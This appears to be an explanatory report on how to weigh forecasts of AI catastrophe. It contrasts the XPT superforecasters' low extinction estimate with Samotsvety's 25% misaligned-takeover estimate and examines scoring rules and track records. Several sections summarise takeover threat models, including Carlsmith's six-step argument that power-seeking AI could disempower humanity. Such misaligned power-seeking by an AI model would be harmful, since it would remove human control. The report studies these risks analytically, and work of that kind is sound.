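# Highly rated forecasters who assign high probabilities to AI catastrophe

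## The inference from forecasting skill to low AI risk, and the forecasters who do not fit it

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Over the past fifteen years, such tournaments have identified a small number of people who forecast much better than everyone else and mostly stay better from one year to the next. Researchers have since asked some of them how likely AI is to kill or disempower humanity this century, a question that cannot be scored in time to be useful.

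The best-known estimate from skilled forecasters comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster (someone certified for top accuracy on short-run questions) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Many people treat that number as the view of skilled forecasters in general. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper that weighs the growth AI might bring against the danger, includes a scenario with a 0.38% risk called "Nothing Ever Changes", which it labels "Superforecasters".

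Other forecasters with strong records disagree. Samotsvety, a small team known for winning a forecasting competition on technology and security, put the probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, fall in between, at about a 3% risk of extinction or near-extinction from AI as of March 2026. So a reader who wants to rely on forecasting skill has to weigh the low estimates against the high ones.

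### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The questions were the kind intelligence analysts face, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, and that it won every year by a wide margin.

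*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that most of the project's questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year ahead. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed said that the organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer fell between 10% and 90%.

At the end of each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them together in teams for the next year. If luck alone had put them in the top 2%, only about 2% of them should have got there again, but roughly 70% did. Across all the volunteers, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

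The 70% figure probably overstates individual talent a little, because superforecasters spent their second year working with other superforecasters. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, the teams did better in all four years. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, which introduced the elite teams to psychologists, describes their members as "partly discovered and partly created". The correlation of 0.65 is harder to attribute to the elite teams, since most of the people it is based on never joined one. After the tournaments, a successor company, Good Judgment Inc, took over certifying superforecasters.

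### The Brier score

IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over questions, and lower is better.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues use the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. Assad stayed, so the outcome counts as 0, and a forecaster who said 40% would score (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. If Assad had fallen, the same forecast would have scored (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

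Sources report these scores on two scales. IARPA used the original version of the rule, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives scores twice as large as those in this report. A score of 0.30 is respectable on IARPA's scale, but on this report's scale it is worse than the score from answering 50% every time. The best individual score in the second year, converted to this report's scale, was 0.07, on questions where random guessing would have scored about 0.27.

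The rule has a useful property. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right comes from the event's uncertainty, and no forecaster can change it. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. So forecasters score best, on average, by stating what they believe.

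The same term makes the Brier score a weak test of forecasts about rare events. If the true chance of an event is 0.4% and a forecaster says 4%, the tenfold error worsens the forecaster's score by only 0.0013 on average. The gap between the best individual and the control group in the project's second year was more than 0.1. Yet on a question about extinction, a tenfold difference is most of what people are arguing over. An excellent Brier score earned on questions in the 10% to 90% range is therefore very weak evidence of whether a forecaster can tell 0.4% from 4%.

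### Four outcomes that go by the name of AI risk

Forecasters who give numbers for "AI risk" have often answered different questions. Four outcomes come up again and again.

- **AI catastrophe**, in the XPT and on Metaculus, is an AI-caused event in which at least about 10% of humans die within five years.
- **AI extinction**, in the XPT, means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000.
- **Existential catastrophe** is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates people often set beside the XPT's, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".
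- **Misaligned AI takeover** means that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humans, whether or not anyone dies.

Some invented cases show how the definitions come apart.

| What happens | Catastrophe | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Misaligned takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen; 15% of humanity dies and the rest recover | Yes | No | No | No |
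| A government uses obedient AI to make its tyranny permanent, without mass killing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Misaligned AI systems take control for good and leave people alive but powerless | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI systems take control and kill everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Extinction counts as both a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe, except in unusual cases (a population that dwindles over a century, or a few thousand survivors who rebuild). Catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A takeover that humans never reverse is normally an existential catastrophe, but that category also includes other outcomes, as Samotsvety (2022) notes in a footnote to its estimates.

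Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so a forecaster's probability for extinction should never exceed their probability for existential catastrophe, but it can be lower by any amount. A forecaster could consistently put takeover at 25% and extinction at 0.38% if they expected that AI systems in control would mostly leave people alive. Comparing Samotsvety's 25% directly with the XPT's 0.38% therefore overstates the disagreement, though it is hard to say by how much.

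### The inference from skill

The argument from the XPT to reassurance is seldom written out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Forecasting skill is real, and it shows in track records.
2. That skill carries over to long-run questions about AI.
3. The forecasters with the best track records give low probabilities of AI extinction.
4. So the probability of AI extinction is probably low.

The first premise is in good shape, for the reasons given above.

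Most of the doubt concerns the second. In its favour, people in the Good Judgment Project who did well on one region or question format tended to do well on others, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in accuracy. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that good forecasters have broad truth-finding habits rather than tricks peculiar to geopolitics. That seems right, but the evidence is limited because all of those questions resolved within a few years.

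Tetlock, whose research did much to establish that superforecasters exist, has written that nobody has yet shown an ability to forecast politics or economics a decade ahead, except where the answer is "excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier study of expert judgment, accuracy fell towards chance by five years out. The XPT's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, calls the evidence that superforecasters'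 accuracy extends to technical fields like AI "limited". So the people who produced the 0.38% figure do not vouch for the assumption that would make it reassuring, which is that forecasting skill carries over to questions about AI catastrophe.

The XPT median is the main evidence for the third premise, but it is not the only low figure. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while a concerned group of domain experts put it at 20%. But the organisers recruited those 22 people because they disagreed, so the study is a poor guide to what skilled forecasters typically think.

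### What a counterexample can refute

People who reject the argument usually cite a case, and it matters which premise the case is about. A superforecaster whose accuracy collapsed would be weak evidence against premise 1, because the premise requires only that skill persist on average. It is therefore compatible with the fact that about 30% of superforecasters lost their status from one year to the next.

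Some good forecasters have done badly on AI questions, which counts against premise 2. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The XPT's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

A forecaster with an excellent record and a high estimate counts against premise 3. This is the role that Samotsvety plays.

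The objections to premise 2 and premise 3 are hard to combine. If skill on short-run questions is not evidence of skill at forecasting AI in 2100, then Samotsvety's record adds no weight to its 25% estimate, and the superforecasters' records add none to their 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies this objection consistently and sets aside both the high and the low numbers. Anyone who cites Samotsvety as a reason to worry more has to accept at least a weak form of premise 2.

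Premise 3 can also mean two things. If it means that every forecaster with a top record gives a low number, one exception would refute it. There are several exceptions in Samotsvety, at least for takeover. Eleven members answered the group's takeover question, and the lowest answer was 3%. Samotsvety's track-record page lists four of the eleven as superforecasters, so "superforecasters all think the risk is below 1%" is false if the risk is takeover. These answers do not strictly refute the same claim about extinction, since a takeover need not kill anyone.

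The premise can be read as a statistical claim that forecasters with top records *typically* give low numbers, and a handful of exceptions do little to weaken it. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered the XPT's question about AI extinction. If the eleven people from Samotsvety had also answered, and had all given estimates near the top of the range, the median would have moved from between the superforecasters' 44th and 45th lowest answers to their 50th lowest, which is probably a small change. To overturn the statistical claim, a critic would need evidence about skilled forecasters as a group, for example that those who entered the XPT were unusual in some way that lowered their estimates.

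Superforecasters tend to give low estimates of AI risk, but this does not show that their forecasting skill is the reason. They might instead agree because they share a temperament or a social circle. If skill were the cause, we would expect more accurate forecasters to give lower estimates than less accurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved and found that the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk was close to zero.

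### Where the competitions end

The Samotsvety team earned its record in competition, winning the 2020 and 2021 seasons of CSET-Foretell (later INFER), although its AI estimates appeared in a blog post and the superforecasters' came out of a tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its home page, drew the same kind of conclusion from those wins that others draw from the XPT. He wrote that if tournaments exist to show whom to trust, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'".

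Only the AI risk estimates were made outside competition. In September 2022 Eli Lifland, one of the team's founders, surveyed the members, partly because a reader had asked for their numbers and partly because a charitable funder, the FTX Foundation, had asked for forecasts about advanced AI. Nobody scored the answers, and the members had no time to write out their reasons.

The XPT required more effort from its participants, who spent months in discussion and could win prizes for well-argued rationales. But their answers about 2100 haven't been scored against outcomes either. The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earned points by predicting other participants' answers. A forecaster can score very well this way even if the whole group is wrong.

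## Checking a forecasting team's track record

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched the competition that Samotsvety won in 2020 and 2021, calling it Foretell. The University of Maryland then ran it as INFER, before RAND took over. The competition has closed, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative keeps a read-only archive of each season's standings, so outsiders can check the team's own account of its results.

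### The two winning seasons

The table gives relative Brier scores, where lower is better and zero means no better than the typical forecaster. The 2020 row and the last row come from Samotsvety's current track-record page. The middle row comes from an older copy of that page, with most entries dated September 2022.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Professional forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
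| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021, older figures | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 |
| 2021, current figures | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The 2021 figures probably changed because some of that season's questions took until September 2023 to resolve. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's profile of Eli Lifland, seven of his questions closed after mid-September 2022 and improved his total by about 0.53. Most of that improvement came from one question about whether the Chinese politician Chen Min'er would join the Politburo Standing Committee.

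Scott Alexander wrote that Samotsvety won by "an absolutely obscene margin" and was about twice as good as the runner-up. That matches the older 2021 figures, but the current ones give a ratio of 3.7, and the ratio for 2020 is almost 15. These ratios don't measure how much more accurate Samotsvety was. The second team in 2020 was barely better than the typical forecaster, so its score was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number turns even a small lead into a large ratio.

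Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere were the only members of the winning team. In 2020 they finished fifth, sixth and seventh individually out of 152 ranked forecasters. For 2021, when the platform ranked 397 people, the current page lists first, second, fourth and fifth place, although the team had only three members. The fourth place seems to belong to Molly Hickman, another Samotsvety member, whose own entry lists it. This looks like careless updating rather than deception, but it is a reason to prefer the organisers' standings to the team's summary.

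### How the relative score works

Cultivate Labs supplied the software for both INFER and Good Judgment Open, a public platform run by Good Judgment Inc. It uses the same doubled Brier scale as IARPA. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula for one question:

score = (1/*T*) × Σ (*B*ₜ − *M*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of days the question was open, *B*ₜ is the forecaster's Brier score on day *t*, and *M*ₜ is the median score that day among everyone with an active forecast. The sum covers only the days when the forecaster had an active forecast.

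Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and resolves "yes". A forecaster joins halfway through and says 80%, which scores 0.08 a day, while the median forecaster says 60% and scores 0.32. The daily difference is −0.24. Since the forecaster was active for half the days, the score for the question is −0.12. If the forecaster had said 80% from the first day, the score would have been −0.24.

The score on a single question can't be below −2, so −3.259 must be a total over several questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, confirm that Foretell ranked people by the sum of their scores. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) likewise describes a cumulative score and allows forecasters to skip questions. Answering more questions therefore improves the total score of anyone who usually beats the crowd.

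It is less clear whether answering more questions helps people who are no better than the crowd, because descriptions of the scoring rule differ. Sempere and Lawsen describe a comparison with the average of everyone's scores, and they prove that copying the crowd's average forecast under this rule never hurts and usually helps. Schuler and colleagues describe a comparison with the median score. Copying the median forecast on a yes-or-no question then earns zero, so answering more questions helps only people who can beat the median.

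Team size could also inflate a team's score, but it probably did not inflate Samotsvety's. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's profile of Yagudin, who came seventh in 2020, his scores on his 15 questions that season add up to −0.587. His two teammates finished ahead of him, so the three members' totals must add up to −1.76 or lower. The team's score was −0.912, so it can't have been the sum of its members' scores. It may have been an average, or a score for their pooled forecast.

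### How much of the lead could be luck

A forecaster's average score per question gives a better idea of their edge than the total does. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists scores for the last 36 questions to close in Lifland's 2021 season. They add up to −2.34, or −0.065 per question, which is about what a forecaster gains by saying 9% when the crowd says 20%, on an event that doesn't happen. Sempere and Lawsen say good forecasters tend to average below −0.05, so Lifland's edge is good by that standard, though "obscene" seems too strong a word for it.

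A few questions supply much of the total. Four of Lifland's 36 account for just over half of it:

- whether Chen Min'er would join the Standing Committee (−0.43)
- how many Chinese chipmakers would face new export controls (−0.29)
- US trade with China in 2021 (−0.27)
- American opinion of China in a 2022 survey (−0.26)

Two-thirds of Yagudin's total for 2020 came from two questions, one about Microsoft buying TikTok and the other about private messages from a Twitter hack being leaked.

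*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a 2023 chapter on finding good forecasters, defines skill as consistently strong performance relative to others and notes that assessing people on many questions reduces the role of luck. A rough calculation shows that one season is not enough to rule out luck. Given how widely Lifland's 36 scores vary, a forecaster with no edge would average −0.065 or better about once in a thousand tries, if the questions were independent. But 397 people were ranked, so even if none of them had any edge, there would be perhaps a one-in-three chance that at least one did that well.

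The team's wins in both seasons are stronger evidence than its three members' individual places, which add less than they seem to because the members' results were correlated. Lifland and Yagudin, for example, both gained about 0.19 from the question of whether NVIDIA would buy the chip designer Arm, and both lost points on the number of H-1B visas that large technology companies would get.

Samotsvety's forecasters did not always agree. The team's page mentions a large winning bet on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but their results on INFER's question about the invasion differed. Lifland beat the median forecaster by 0.13, while Yagudin, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, did slightly worse than the median.

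### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score on a single forecast by reporting the probability they believe, but this may not hold when a platform averages Brier scores over the days a question is open. Sempere and Lawsen prove that on Cultivate's platforms, a forecaster with correct beliefs can sometimes improve their expected score by entering a much higher probability than the one they believe.

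An invented case shows how. A question will stay open for ten days unless the event happens, in which case it closes at once. The event has a 10% chance of happening on the first day and no chance after that. If it happens, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast makes up only a tenth. A forecaster who enters *q* on the first day therefore faces an expected penalty proportional to

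0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × *q*²/10,

which is smallest when *q* is about 53%. So the forecaster knows that the chance is 10% and does best by saying 53%.

Sempere was on the winning team. The paper quotes his teammate Yagudin as an example of a forecaster thinking about points. Yagudin was commenting on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points", he wrote, adding that a "no" would come too late for him to care. The question closed in September 2023 and improved his 2021 total by 0.11.

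This kind of play probably explains little of the team's lead. Every competitor faced the same rule, and Lifland's four biggest gains came from questions where an early "yes" offered little or no reward.

### Reading the Good Judgment Open figures

Outside INFER, Samotsvety's page mostly cites Good Judgment Open. For twelve of the team's sixteen listed members, the page gives a Brier score, the median forecaster's score and the ratio of the first to the second. The ratios run from 0.63 (Jonathan Mann) to 0.82 (a member who goes by belikewater). Lower Brier scores are better, so all twelve did better than the median forecaster.

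The median ranges from 0.246 to 0.372 depending on the member, presumably because it covers only the questions that member answered. That makes the raw scores almost useless for comparing people. Vidur Kapur's raw score of 0.276 is the worst of the twelve, yet he beat his median by more than most of the others did.

Ratios partly solve this problem, but they still depend on which questions people choose. Suppose a forecaster always knows the true probability and the crowd is always off by 15 percentage points. On events with a 5% chance, their expected scores are 0.095 and 0.14, a ratio of 0.68. On events with a 40% chance, they are 0.48 and 0.525, a ratio of 0.91. The forecaster's advantage is the same in both cases, but unavoidable uncertainty makes up more of the score on the harder questions.

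Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, points out that this uncertainty is the same for everyone answering the same questions, so it cancels when you subtract one person's score from another's. Among Samotsvety's forecasters, Mann has a much better ratio than Kapur (0.63 against 0.74), but Kapur beat his median by slightly more than Mann beat his (0.096 against 0.090).

Choosing easy questions also improves a forecaster's average Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average of 0.09, on the scale from 0 to 1, should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even when they know the probability exactly.

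Scores also depend on how often forecasters update, because Good Judgment Open carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it. Gregory Lewis, a Samotsvety member, notes in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* that people can improve their scores by routinely lowering a forecast as a deadline approaches, which takes diligence more than judgment. People who stop logging in can see their scores get worse. According to Sam Glover's entry, his score has "increased significantly" (got worse) since he became inactive in late 2021, possibly because of forecasts he left in place.

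The age of the figures is also uncertain. Most entries on the current page are dated May 2023, but seven of the twelve members have the same scores as on the older copy, to the third decimal. Those members may have stopped forecasting, or somebody may have changed the dates without checking the scores.

The page also lists first places and other high finishes in particular contests. Lewis warns against judging people by their best rankings, because contests with few questions reward overconfidence and luck. His own results ranged from the top 0.1% in one set of questions to around the 60th percentile in another, and a fair record would include both.

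### Members who are also superforecasters

Eight of the sixteen people on Samotsvety's current list are Good Judgment superforecasters. The older copy listed five of fifteen as superforecasters, and its entries for the other three, Mann, belikewater and Jared Leibowich, did not mention the title. Comparisons between "Samotsvety" and "the superforecasters" therefore involve two groups that share members.

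About half the team's members, eight people, are certified superforecasters, and the three members who won the INFER seasons are not among them. Alexander's description of the team as "some of the best superforecasters in the world" therefore doesn't fit the winners if "superforecaster" means someone with the certificate. Crediting every member with both the certificate and the victories overstates their records.

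For those who do have the certificate, it partly repeats the evidence from their Good Judgment Open scores. Sempere and Lawsen say that Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top of that platform, though Lewis notes that it does not explain exactly how it chooses them.

### Comparable groups

INFER's professional forecasters (INFER Pros) are the nearest comparison, since they competed in the same 2021 season. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says that the programme invited people with strong records and paid them a monthly stipend. The Pros' score of −0.267 is far behind Samotsvety's −3.259, but both scores are totals, and a group that answered fewer questions or started later would have a total closer to zero at the same level of skill. The groups also overlap, since Samotsvety lists four of its members as current or former INFER Pros.

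Some of the public evidence on Metaculus's expert forecasters comes from comparisons with AI. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that on 464 Metaculus questions, the frontier models of the time appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than experts with good records. A high rank on Metaculus's older points leaderboard is weaker evidence of accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of its top ten forecasters was less accurate per question than the community's combined forecast. One of the two, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought someone could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median. Metaculus later introduced new scores, one of which still rises with the number of accurate predictions a person makes.

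Superforecasters have a recent public record on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a 2026 post from the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks them first with a Brier score of 0.086, ahead of the best AI systems at 0.103. Two forecasters, Leibowich and Tolga Bilge, belong to both Samotsvety and the Swift Centre, another forecasting group, so the two groups' forecasts would not be fully independent.

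These records come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the groups. They suggest that Samotsvety's winners are strong forecasters, but they give no good reason to think that Samotsvety is more accurate than superforecasters or Metaculus's experts.

### How much of the record is about AI

CSET built Foretell around specific, near-term questions on technology and security. It quoted Tetlock, Mellers and a co-author on the drawback of this approach: "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". Profile pages from the RAND Forecasting Initiative show the effect in practice.

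| Forecaster and season | Questions counted | Questions naming AI or machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yagudin, 2020 | all 15 | 3 |
| Lifland, 2020 | the 20 that closed last | 5 |
| Yagudin, 2021 | the 20 that closed last | 2 |
| Lifland, 2021 | the 36 that closed last | 7 |

Three more entries, all from 2020, concern facial recognition. The AI questions asked for figures such as the number of AI papers posted in six months, the number of job advertisements requiring machine learning, or the share of news articles about AI that dealt with privacy. None of the listed questions asked what AI systems would be able to do or whether they would cause harm. Lifland's seven AI questions from 2021 contributed −0.33 to his −2.34, so most of his lead came from other subjects.

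Most of the questions covered periods of a few months to a year. The antitrust question covered the longest period, four years.

A high rank on an AI leaderboard would also be weak evidence of forecasting skill. In autumn 2024, twelve of the top twenty forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard had answered only one question.

### A checklist for other teams

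- Find out which members earned the record, and whether they also made the estimate in question.
- Check whether the score is a total or an average. If it is a total, divide it by the number of questions.
- Remove the two or three best questions and see how much of the lead remains.
- Compare forecasters only on the same questions over the same days, and subtract their scores instead of dividing them.
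- Look for a second season, and for the contests that the team does not mention.
- Take the figures from the organiser's site, and note their date.
- Count the questions on the relevant subject and see how far ahead they looked.

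## Reading Samotsvety's AI risk estimates

Samotsvety has published forecasts about advanced AI three times. In September 2022 it estimated the chances of AI takeover and existential catastrophe. In January 2023 it revised its forecast of when AGI would arrive, and in October 2024 it estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a year. People mostly quote the 25% chance of takeover from the 2022 forecast. That figure is conditional, and the eleven forecasters who contributed to it gave very different estimates.

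### The five questions of September 2022

The reader whose request helped prompt the survey was commenting on *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), Lifland's review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Two of the five questions came from that reader, on takeover and on transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Samotsvety published these results:

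| "What's the probability of ..." | Asked by | Pooled forecast | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" | Reader | 25% | 3% and 91.5% |
| "Transformative AI (TAI) by 2100, barring pre-TAI catastrophe" | Reader | 81% | 45% and 99.5% |
| "existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI being developed by 2070" | FTX Foundation | 38% | 4% and 98% |
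| "AGI being developed in the next 20 years" | FTX Foundation | 32% | 10% and 70% |
| "AGI being developed by 2100" | FTX Foundation | 73% | 45% and 80% |

The abbreviation APS comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) and stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would gain by having power over people.

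The condition "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" excludes futures in which something else, such as a nuclear war, wrecks civilisation before such systems exist. The probability of takeover without this condition is therefore a little below 25%. For 2100, the members gave 81% to transformative AI with a similar condition and 73% to AGI without one. If they treated the two terms as equivalent, they thought there was roughly a 10% chance of a catastrophe coming first (0.73/0.81 is about 0.90), which would put the probability of takeover between 22% and 23%. One member gave 99.5% to transformative AI but at most 80% to AGI, and so either put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at about one in five or distinguished between the terms.

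The FTX Foundation's definition of AGI is also broader than it looks. Beckstead, who then worked at the foundation's Future Fund, described a world in which a computer program can do any human's job for $25 an hour or less. The definition also includes AI that transforms the world as profoundly in some other way, and it automatically includes AI that causes human extinction, even if that AI can't do every human's job.

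### Why 25% and 38% don't compare directly

The 38% forecast is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. It covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, with or without a takeover, at any date. The 25% forecast covers only an AI takeover by 2100, and it includes futures in which powerful AI never arrives.

The 25% for takeover can't be compared directly with the 38% for catastrophe, because only the 38% assumes AGI. Dividing 25% by the 81% for transformative AI gives about 31% for takeover if transformative AI arrives, which is a fairer figure to set beside 38%. On that rough comparison, takeover accounts for most of the risk in the members' estimates. Lifland wrote that he gave most weight to takeover, though other kinds of catastrophe were "non-negligible".

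The survey didn't ask how likely AGI was by 2070, so the unconditional probability of existential catastrophe has to be estimated. The probability of AGI by 2070 should lie between the 32% for the next 20 years and the 73% for 2100. Multiplying each by 38% gives a range of 12% to 28%, before adding anything for AGI that arrives after 2070. This range is approximate, since multiplying two pooled forecasts doesn't generally give the same result as multiplying each person's answers and then pooling the products.

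Samotsvety's estimates were high even by the standards of the Future Fund, which had asked for them and already treated AI as one of its top priorities. Beckstead's own figures were 15% for a catastrophe from loss of control given AGI by 2070, 20% for AGI by the start of 2043 and 60% for AGI by 2100. Samotsvety gave a higher probability on all three questions, though some of the gap on the first is explained by Beckstead's 15% covering fewer kinds of catastrophe than Samotsvety's 38%.

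### How the members prepared

The team discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Most members had read it, though those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five had some AI expertise. Lifland's consisted of undergraduate research on making AI systems robust to attack and a job applying AI to reasoning.

Carlsmith breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

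1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
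6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying the six probabilities gives the overall risk. Carlsmith estimated this risk at about 5% in April 2021 and had raised his estimate to above 10% by May 2022.

Almost every member of the team put the probability of power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more. Lifland wrote in the review that he had expected "tons of skepticism" from them. Because of the meetings, the members had thought about the subject more than most generalist forecasters have. But their eleven answers aren't independent, because they had worked through the same argument together.

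The post with the results contains no rationales. Lifland was the only member who published any reasoning at the time, for a personal estimate of 35%, so outsiders can't tell which steps the others disagreed about. Takeover corresponds roughly to the first five of the six steps. A forecaster who gives each of those five steps a 50% chance ends up at about 3%, the lowest answer in the survey, while one who gives each of them 98% ends up at about 90%, close to the highest. The forecaster with the lowest answer may therefore have been unsure about every step without rejecting any of them.

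### From eleven answers to one number

For each question, Lifland dropped the single highest and single lowest forecast, leaving nine, and took the geometric mean of the odds. The second part works like this:

1. Convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% becomes odds of 1, and 10% becomes 1/9.
2. Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of forecasts.
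3. Convert the result, *O*, back into a probability, *O*/(1 + *O*).

For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the product of the odds is 1/9, its square root is 1/3, and the pooled probability is 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer as multiplying and taking a root, so people also call the method "averaging log odds".

On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 1%. One very low forecast can therefore pull the combined estimate far down, which is why Samotsvety drops the extremes. Samotsvety (2022) had used the same rule that March, when eight forecasters estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion over the next month. Their combined estimate was 24 in a million with the extremes removed. Including all eight forecasts lowered it to 3.1 in a million, because one forecaster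 had said one in ten billion.

Leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts had a much smaller effect on the AI estimates, and it lowered them. Restoring the published extremes of 3% and 91.5% raises the takeover estimate from 25% to about 27%, and restoring 4% and 98% raises the estimate for existential catastrophe from 38% to about 42%. The takeover estimate rises because the midpoint between 3% and 91.5% on the log-odds scale is about 37%, which is above 25%.

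A median or an ordinary average for 2022 would require the individual answers, which the post doesn't give.

### The timelines update of January 2023

Four months later the research group Epoch, which was reviewing forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, asked the team for a new one. Samotsvety (2023) reports the answers of eight members. On average they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average estimate of the year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving was 2041.

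Samotsvety's forecasts rose more between September and January than its description of the earlier ones as "a bit lower" suggests. In September the team gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. In January it gave almost the same chance of AGI by a date twelve years earlier.

A change of definition could explain part of the difference. This time AGI meant a system that could pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine and human participants try hard to prove they are human. The human participants had to be in the top 5% for general knowledge and have experts to consult. An AI would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. The team acknowledged that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become hugely valuable, so it told forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

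The team mostly cited a change of method. Some members still gave substantial weight to simple base rates, such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an unprecedented event from how long it has gone without happening. But the group had moved towards thinking through AI progress year by year, including what might slow it down. The 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. Members had also spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems, and had noticed that Microsoft was in talks to invest more in OpenAI.

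The update gives no new estimate for takeover or existential catastrophe, so the 25% and 38% figures are still based on the longer timelines Samotsvety had in September 2022.

### A million deaths within ten years

The October 2024 exercise covered many possible disasters, from war to alien invasion. For each one, forecasters estimated the probability that it would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Samotsvety put AI at about 10%, below war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) but well above climate change (2.5%) and biological weapons (2.2%).

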